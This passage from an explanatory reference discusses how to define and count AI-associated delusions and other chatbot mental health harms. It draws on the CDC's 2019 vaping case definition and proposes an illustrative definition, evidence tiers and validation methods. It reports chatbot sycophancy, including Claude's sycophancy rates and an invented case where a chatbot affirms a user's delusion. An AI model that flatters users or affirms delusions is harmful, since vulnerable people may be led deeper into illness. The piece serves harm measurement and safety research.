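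OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a method that deals with case mix more directly. Before release, the new model rewrites the final reply in users' real conversations with the old one, and software labels the results. In a comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, replies that broke the mental health rules fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of all conversation turns. Both models answered the same users, so a different mix of users could not have caused the fall. The method can't show how a conversation would have developed if the new model had answered from the beginning. Because the rate covers turns on every subject, it isn't comparable with the cuts in the table above.

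Changing what counts as a failure has a similar effect to changing which conversations count. OpenAI's standard tests check the last reply in a conversation, but its tests on simulated long conversations measure the share of all replies that comply. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.1% on mental health by that second measure in OpenAI's August 2026 update. If each conversation had 20 replies, the share of conversations with at least one bad reply would be about 32% if the errors were independent, and about 2% if every reply was bad in any conversation that had a bad one.

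### Ranking by frequency or by severity

Even with perfect measurements, a company would still have to decide which harm to work on first. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common among mental health emergencies and their symptoms tend to be serious. That reasoning combines frequency with severity, but the most frequent harm may not be the most severe. The numbers in the next table are invented.

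| Harm | Users affected per million | Share who enter hospital | Hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 1,500 | 1% | 15 |
| Reassurance-seeking in OCD | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Psychosis or mania | 700 | 10% | 70 |
| Worsened eating disorder | 200 | 20% | 40 |

Ranked by number of users affected, emotional dependence comes first and eating disorders last. Eating disorders come first when harms are ranked by the risk to each affected person, while psychosis and mania cause the most admissions. Harms can also be ranked by their total duration. If dependence lasted two years and a psychotic or manic episode six weeks, dependence would account for 156,000 weeks of harm and psychosis and mania for 4,200, though a week of psychosis is usually far worse than a week of dependence.

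Failure rates can mislead in the same way. The blogger Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Spirituality looks like the priority by rate, but relationships could still account for more sycophantic conversations. If there were 400 conversations about relationships for every 100 about spirituality, Claude would be sycophantic in 100 of those about relationships and 38 of those about spirituality.

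An engineer who wanted to reduce the total number of sycophantic replies would start with conversations about relationships. A psychiatrist might start with spirituality, because many reported delusions have spiritual or messianic themes and one bad conversation about spirituality could do more damage. To choose between them, the company would need to know how often sycophancy in each kind of conversation leads to harm, which a count of replies doesn't measure.

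## How should a chatbot harm be defined?

The closest precedent for defining a chatbot harm is probably the rule CDC wrote in 2019 for lung injuries linked to vaping. The product was fairly new, doctors didn't know what was making people ill, and no single test could identify the illness. By 27 August, 25 states had reported 215 possible cases. Three days later CDC had a case definition, which Schier, Meiman and colleagues (2019), in *Severe Pulmonary Disease Associated with Electronic-Cigarette–Product Use*, published with advice for doctors. A confirmed case had to meet four criteria:

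- The patient had vaped, or inhaled vapour from a cannabis concentrate, in the 90 days before the symptoms began.
- A chest X-ray or CT scan showed abnormal patches in the lungs.
- Tests found no lung infection.
- The medical record contained no other plausible diagnosis, such as heart disease or cancer.

A probable case could involve an infection, or lack the tests to rule one out, as long as the treating doctors believed infection wasn't the sole cause.

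The definition didn't name a chemical or require fat-filled immune cells in the lungs, which some doctors had found in patients and hoped to use for diagnosis. Schier and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cells were part of the disease or only a sign of vaping. The definition covered all vaping, whether of nicotine or of THC, the main psychoactive component of cannabis.

The August definition did not require a particular substance, so investigators could compare products among the patients. Of the 2,022 hospital patients whose products were known, 82% reported using THC (Krishnasamy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2020, *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak*). CDC's *New Cases in Outbreak of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use-Associated Lung Injury* reports that laboratories found vitamin E acetate, an additive in some THC products, in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and none of the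 healthy people tested. If the definition had required a substance and investigators had guessed the wrong one, it could have excluded the patients who would have revealed the mistake.

### How CDC used and revised the rule

The criteria barely changed in the next version, CDC's *2019 Lung Injury Surveillance Primary Case Definitions* (2019), dated 18 September. According to a note in it, the definitions are for surveillance rather than diagnosis and may change. By 14 January 2020, states had reported 2,668 hospitalized patients, of whom 1,401 were confirmed cases and 1,267 were probable cases. Counting only confirmed cases would have cut the total by almost half.

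In the more noticeable revision, from 4 December, CDC (2019) limited its reports to hospitalized patients and all deaths, and removed 175 milder cases from its earlier national counts, leaving 2,291. Some states had already been looking only for hospitalized patients. Washington State's *2019 Lung Injury Surveillance Case Definition* (2019), for example, copies CDC's criteria under a note limiting the investigation to severe hospitalized cases. The December change therefore made the states' numbers easier to compare but left out milder illness.

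Krishnasamy and colleagues accept that the definition's high sensitivity probably lowered its specificity, so that it counted some patients who didn't have the disease. They give this as one possible reason 14% of patients reported vaping only nicotine. Other patients may have misreported what they used, or nicotine products may have injured some people.

The exclusions soon had to cover a new disease. In April 2020, while COVID-19 was spreading, California hospitals admitted eight patients with vaping-related lung injuries. COVID-19 can also damage the lungs, but Armatas, Heinzerling and Wilken (2020), in *E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use–Associated Lung Injury Cases During the COVID-19 Response*, report that all eight tested negative for the virus, seven of them at least twice. A fixed list of infections would have been out of date within months, but CDC's 2019 definition could cover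 COVID-19 because it required negative results on any infection test that a patient's condition called for, as well as on the tests it named.

Psychiatrists have nothing like a lung scan for delusions, so a chatbot definition will depend more on judgement.

### An illustrative definition

The definition below applies these lessons to AI-associated delusions. It is this reference's own illustration and not a standard, and nobody has tested it. Call it version 0.1, December 2026. A case is one episode, in one person, that meets five criteria:

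1. **Exposure.** The person spent at least ten hours talking to AI chatbots within some 30-day period.
2. **Symptoms.** The person firmly held a belief despite clear evidence against it, and others of the same culture or religion did not share it. The belief caused marked distress, disrupted everyday life or led to dangerous acts.
3. **Timing.** The belief began or clearly intensified during those 30 days or the 30 days after them.
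4. **Link.** The person discussed the belief with a chatbot while it was developing, or the belief was about the chatbot.
5. **Exclusions.** The belief was not part of a story, role-play or joke, and no drug or medical condition fully explains the episode.

The ten-hour threshold is arbitrary, but some threshold is necessary. CDC could accept any vaping within 90 days because a patient also needed an abnormal scan. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so "any use" would exclude few of a psychiatrist's patients. Investigators should record the actual hours so that later researchers can raise the threshold without going back to the patients.

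The time window starts when heavy use begins rather than at first use. Morrin and colleagues report a median of 12 months of chatbot use among the 64 Human Line Project accounts that gave a duration. A rule that required symptoms within 90 days of opening a chatbot account would probably miss many of these people.

Because the symptom criterion doesn't mention chatbots, researchers can apply it alone to every patient on a ward and then compare heavy chatbot users with everyone else. They couldn't make that comparison using all five criteria, because only chatbot users could meet them all.

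The link criterion doesn't require the chatbot to have agreed with the belief. Requiring agreement would assume that sycophancy is to blame, much as naming a chemical in the definition of vaping injuries would have assumed that the chemical was to blame. A rater should record whether the chatbot affirmed the belief, questioned it or did neither. A reply affirms a belief if it states or assumes the belief is true, or adds a detail to it. Sympathy for a frightened person doesn't count as affirmation. Clara, the invented patient whose chatbot denied being conscious, would be a case under this rule, and her record would show that the chatbot had responded well.

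The phrase "fully explains" comes from the probable tier of the vaping definition, which could include patients with an infection if it wasn't the sole cause of their illness. Earlier psychosis, lost sleep and recreational drugs are recorded but don't automatically exclude anyone. The man who took sodium bromide is excluded because poisoning accounts for his psychosis, and his injury belongs in a separate category for harmful advice.

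#### Evidence and tiers

The weakest piece of evidence sets a case's tier. For example, a case with confirmed evidence on four criteria and suspected evidence on the fifth is a suspected case.

| Criterion | Suspected | Probable | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Someone reports heavy use | The user or a witness gives dates and rough hours | A chat log or account data shows the hours |
| Symptoms | A lay person's description suggests a delusion | A clinician finds a delusion likely from records or a detailed account | A clinician has examined the person and found a delusion |
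| Timing | The reported order of events fits | The user or a witness can date the change | Dated messages or medical notes show the change |
| Link | The reporter connects the belief with the chatbot | The user or a witness describes the conversations | The log contains the conversations |
| Exclusions | Nothing known rules the case out | A clinician has checked the records for other explanations | A clinician has taken a full history and ordered any necessary tests |

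Keeping the grade for each criterion avoids the problem with a single scale described earlier. The husband whose wife sent a brief message and a damning transcript would be a suspected case, but the separate grades would show that the doubt is about his symptoms, not the conversation.

A rater grades causation separately from the tier, on a scale like those used for drug reactions. The English patient could therefore be a confirmed case in which the chatbot's contribution is only "possible".

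#### Severity, counting and duplicates

Severity is also a separate entry. An episode is severe if it leads to a hospital admission, an arrest, serious injury or death. It is moderate if it causes the person to lose a job, a home or a close relationship, or if it requires outpatient care. All other episodes are mild. An agency that later wants to publish only severe cases, as the CDC did in December 2019, can filter the records without rewriting the definition.

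A new episode begins only if the person has been free of the delusion for at least 60 days. Ms. A, who relapsed after three months, would count as one person with two episodes to assess. Published totals should include both the number of people and the number of episodes.

A hospital, a relative, a lawyer and the chatbot company may all report the same episode. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a similar overlap in American aviation, where at least ten systems besides the main one contributed reports of aircraft hitting wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. Duplicate reports are worth keeping as evidence, as long as each episode is counted only once.

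Matching reports of the same episode requires some identifying information. The Human Line Project removed names and other identifiers before it sent its accounts to Morrin and colleagues, who also screened out duplicates. Removing identifiers protects privacy but would make it hard to tell whether a man and his wife had described the same episode. A registry could turn each name and date of birth into a secret code before deleting them. Two reports with the same code would probably concern the same person.

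### Three invented cases

Marta, 34, has no psychiatric history. For five weeks she talks to a chatbot for three hours a night about a theory that central banks obey a hidden intelligence. The chatbot calls her the first person to see the pattern. She resigns from her job to await instructions, and her parents take her to hospital, where a psychiatrist takes a full history and finds a fixed delusion but no drug use or medical illness. The chat log is intact, and she is classified as a confirmed, severe case.

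Priya, 19, spends four hours a day with a companion app that she calls her boyfriend. She has stopped attending lectures and lost most of her friends. She knows that the app is software. She doesn't count as a case because she has no delusion, though she may be worse off than some people who do. Her report should be recorded under emotional dependence rather than discarded.

Owen, 45, is harder to classify. He has suspected for years that his neighbours watch him. After losing his job, he began drinking heavily and using a chatbot most of the day. His brother reports that Owen now finds coded threats in car number plates and reads the chatbot's interpretations aloud. Owen has deleted the chat log and refuses to see a doctor.

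Owen is a suspected case. His suspicion is old, but the definition includes beliefs that intensify, and his beliefs about the number plates are new. Alcohol might explain the change, though nobody has shown that it does. Recovering the log would improve the evidence of exposure and of the link, but he would remain a suspected case until a clinician had assessed his symptoms. If the clinician concluded that alcohol withdrawal explained the whole episode, Owen would no longer be a case. A reader who thinks he obviously belongs in the count, or obviously doesn't, is probably applying a stricter or looser exclusion rule than the one above.

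### Loose for screening, strict for counting

A safety team and an epidemiologist should not use the same cut-off. Suppose 500 of a million users are true cases. A loose cut-off has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and a strict one has 60% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity.

| Rule | True cases flagged | True cases missed | Other users flagged | Apparent prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 475 | 25 | 9,995 | 1.05% |
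| Strict | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0.04% |

The safety team would want the loose rule. If a flag only makes the chatbot more cautious or triggers a suggestion to take a break, it is reasonable to bother 9,995 people needlessly in order to reach another 175 who need help. That many false flags would be unacceptable if each one locked an account or alerted the police, so a human needs to review a flag before any action that drastic.

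The loose rule would be terrible for measuring prevalence, because its result is 21 times the true 0.05%. Researchers could correct the result with the formula given earlier, but they would need to know the specificity very precisely. If they believed the specificity was 98.95% instead of 99%, their corrected estimate would be about zero. The strict rule's uncorrected result is off by only a fifth.

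Studies of causes also need high specificity, because wrongly included people weaken the apparent link between an exposure and the harm. Haley and colleagues make this argument about Gulf War illness. Suppose 60% of true cases use a chatbot after midnight, compared with 20% of other users. The figure would be 50% among people flagged by the strict rule but 22% among those flagged by the loose rule, so a researcher using the loose rule could easily conclude that late-night use doesn't matter.

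COVID-19 case definitions show the same trade-off. In *Symptom profiles and accuracy of clinical case definitions for COVID-19*, a broader list of symptoms raised sensitivity from 81% to 93% but cut specificity from 47% to 27%. *Performance of existing and novel surveillance case definitions for COVID-19* tested several definitions on people living with an infected person. The CDC's symptom list caught every infection but had poor specificity, while a definition of flu-like illness correctly excluded 90% of uninfected people but missed about half of the infections. None of the existing definitions predicted prevalence well, so the errors of even a stricter definition need to be measured.

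### Testing the definition

To measure those errors, reviewers have to read random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. Reading only the flagged ones shows how many flags are wrong but not how many cases the detector missed.

Suppose a detector flags 2,000 of a million users. Clinicians read the conversations of 400 randomly chosen flagged users and judge 120 (30%) to be true cases, which implies 600 among all the flagged users. They then read the conversations of 5,000 unflagged users and find one case, which implies about 200 missed cases among the 998,000 unflagged users. The detector's estimated sensitivity is therefore 75%, and its estimated specificity is 99.86%.

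The specificity estimate is fairly reliable, but the sensitivity estimate depends on a single person. Finding one case in a sample of 5,000 is consistent with anywhere from about five to 1,100 missed cases, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 35% to 99%. A larger random sample would help, as would oversampling users who came close to being flagged, as described earlier.

The clinicians shouldn't know which conversations the detector flagged, because knowing would affect their judgement of ambiguous ones. At least two should read each conversation independently and report their kappa for each criterion. A single kappa for the whole definition could hide that they agree about hours of use but disagree about delusions.

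Reviewers could agree perfectly about a transcript and still not know whether the writer is ill. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and that some of the highest-risk patients say the least. Validation therefore has to include interviews with consenting users, which would be compared with the transcripts to show how often the written signs correspond to a delusion.

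Error rates also change over time. The sensitivity of the UK's COVID-19 definition was between 81% and 85% for most of the year from June 2020, but fell to 66% between February and April 2021. Specificity was lowest when other respiratory viruses were common. If paranoid role-play became popular, it could similarly lower a chatbot detector's specificity, so a company should retest the detector at fixed intervals and whenever it changes its model.

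#### Recounting when the rule changes

Each published figure should include the version number of the definition used to produce it. The Government of Canada's *National Outbreak Case Definitions* (2019), which closely follows the American vaping definition, lists the dates of its last revision and last review separately, although both are 25 September 2019. If officials later review a definition and leave it unchanged, only the review date changes, so readers can see that officials have checked it.

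When a case definition changes, researchers should apply the new version to the old data. Suppose they count 400 cases in 2027 using version 1.0 and 520 in 2028 using version 1.1, an apparent rise of 30%. If they recount 2027 using version 1.1 and find 500 cases, the rise is only 4%, and the new wording accounts for 100 of the 120 additional cases. CDC did a simple recount of this kind when it removed the 175 milder vaping cases from its earlier totals.

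Old cases can be recounted under a new definition only if someone has kept the underlying facts, such as hours of use and dates of symptoms, as well as the decision on whether each case counted as a harm. If privacy rules require a company to delete old conversations, it could apply both the old and new definitions to incoming cases for a few months before switching, and publish the ratio between the two counts.

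### Current proposals

No group appears to have published a consensus definition of AI-associated psychosis or delusions by early December 2026. In August, Au Yeung and colleagues proposed writing one through a Delphi process, in which experts vote on criteria over several rounds, with a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people with experience of these episodes to take part. They also warn that most published cases come from rich, English-speaking countries, so a panel drawn from those countries could write criteria that fit poorly elsewhere.

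A Delphi process measures agreement among experts, who can agree on a criterion that raters then interpret differently. It would be sensible to give panel members 50 short case histories after each round and ask them to apply the draft definition. If they all vote for "loss of contact with reality" but disagree about people like Owen, the wording needs more work.

#### A technological history

Au Yeung and colleagues also want clinicians to take a "technological history" from anyone with new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour, as they already ask about drugs. The questions would cover:

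- which chatbots the person uses, and whether by text, voice or companion app
- how long, how often and at what hours, including any lost sleep
- what the conversations are about, and whether the patient will share the transcripts
- whether the person has named the chatbot, fallen in love with it or come to think it is conscious
- whether its replies have affected important beliefs or decisions
- how the use has affected work, relationships and self-care
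- what happened during any period without it

Having doctors ask about chatbot use is probably the most useful proposal for counting, and it needs few resources. The answers would supply the exposure, timing and link for the illustrative definition, which the Vanderbilt and Danish researchers had to reconstruct from whatever doctors had happened to write down. Recorded cases would also rise suddenly at any hospital that adopted the practice, so the hospital should note the date when doctors began asking.

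#### The Yellow Card scheme

The Yellow Card scheme is the UK's system for reporting suspected side effects and faulty medical products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs it, and anyone can submit a report. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting it to cover mental health harms from AI.

The scheme accepts reports about software and AI only if they are medical devices. Under MHRA's *Electronic Prescribing and Medicines Administration Systems*, software is likely to be a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), which gives ChatGPT as an example of a large language model, says a general-purpose model is unlikely to qualify if its developer makes no medical claims. So a therapy app might be covered while the chatbot in most of the reported cases is not. This distinction is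 awkward because people use general chatbots for the same purpose as therapy apps. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), which announced a programme to test how to regulate mental health AI, cites research in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health. It adds that some of these chatbots may fall under the device rules and others may not.

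Even a wider scheme would not measure prevalence. According to the MHRA's *What happens after you report?*, the scheme is meant to give early warning that a product may need investigation. It would mostly collect suspected cases, which investigators would have to follow up before counting them as anything more.

Companies could report incidents too, but Wei and Heim point out a conflict between learning from incidents and punishing them. A company that expects a fine for each report has a reason to define incidents narrowly. Wei and Heim suggest that learning and punishment may need separate systems. If the two systems shared a case definition, people could match reports of the same episode across them.

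#### Following trajectories

In *It Is the Journey*, Morrin and colleagues propose judging whole conversations instead of final replies. A harmful spiral can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, but many tests use five turns or fewer. In a 40-turn OpenAI test they cite, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation went on, while the October version was steadier. Harm can also occur without any objectionable reply, such as when a person gradually stops sleeping and seeing friends.

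A case definition should record when a person's belief changed as well as whether it did. A rater could note the first message in which the belief appears, the first reply that affirms it and when the person stops considering other explanations. If the belief was fixed before the chatbot first affirmed it, the chatbot is less likely to have started it. Researchers could also estimate how many turns usually pass before the first sign of danger and compare that number between models.

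Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to send in brief reports of suspected episodes, invite patients to donate their transcripts, and link both to health records of admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Such a registry could produce many of the confirmed cases that other methods can't. It would still miss people who never see a clinician or refuse to donate a transcript.

### Would a definition fix a mistaken idea in place?

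Some psychiatrists will object that it is too early to define chatbot harms. Once a definition exists, researchers recruit patients who fit it, clinics print forms for it, and lawyers argue over it. If the real problem turned out to be lost sleep or mania, with delusions only the most visible result, years of data about delusions could make the mistake hard to see.

The vaping episode gives this worry some support. CDC named the illness after e-cigarettes and vaping in general, and officials kept the name after the evidence pointed strongly to an additive in some cannabis products. But the definition probably helped investigators find that additive, because it gave every state the same rule for choosing whom to study.

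Hospitals, companies and journalists are already counting cases under their own rules, so waiting to define the concept wouldn't keep it open. Some of those rules are unwritten, which makes them harder to criticize and correct. Adopting a case definition also doesn't commit anyone to a new diagnosis. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* found that most respondents in a survey with 97 submissions rejected "AI psychosis" as a separate diagnostic category. Those respondents could accept a rule for counting cases without contradicting themselves. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that the debate over diagnosis shouldn't delay action.

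The objection does justify some precautions. A registry should keep reports that fail a criterion, such as Priya's, so that researchers can look for better groupings. It should also decide in advance what would count against the definition. One such result would be that trained raters still disagree about who is a case after two revisions. Another would be that people who meet the definition have the same course of illness as other patients with delusions, whether or not they stop using chatbots. The definition could also have an expiry date. Version 0.1, for example, might lapse at the end of 2027 unless a panel has tested it and voted to renew it.
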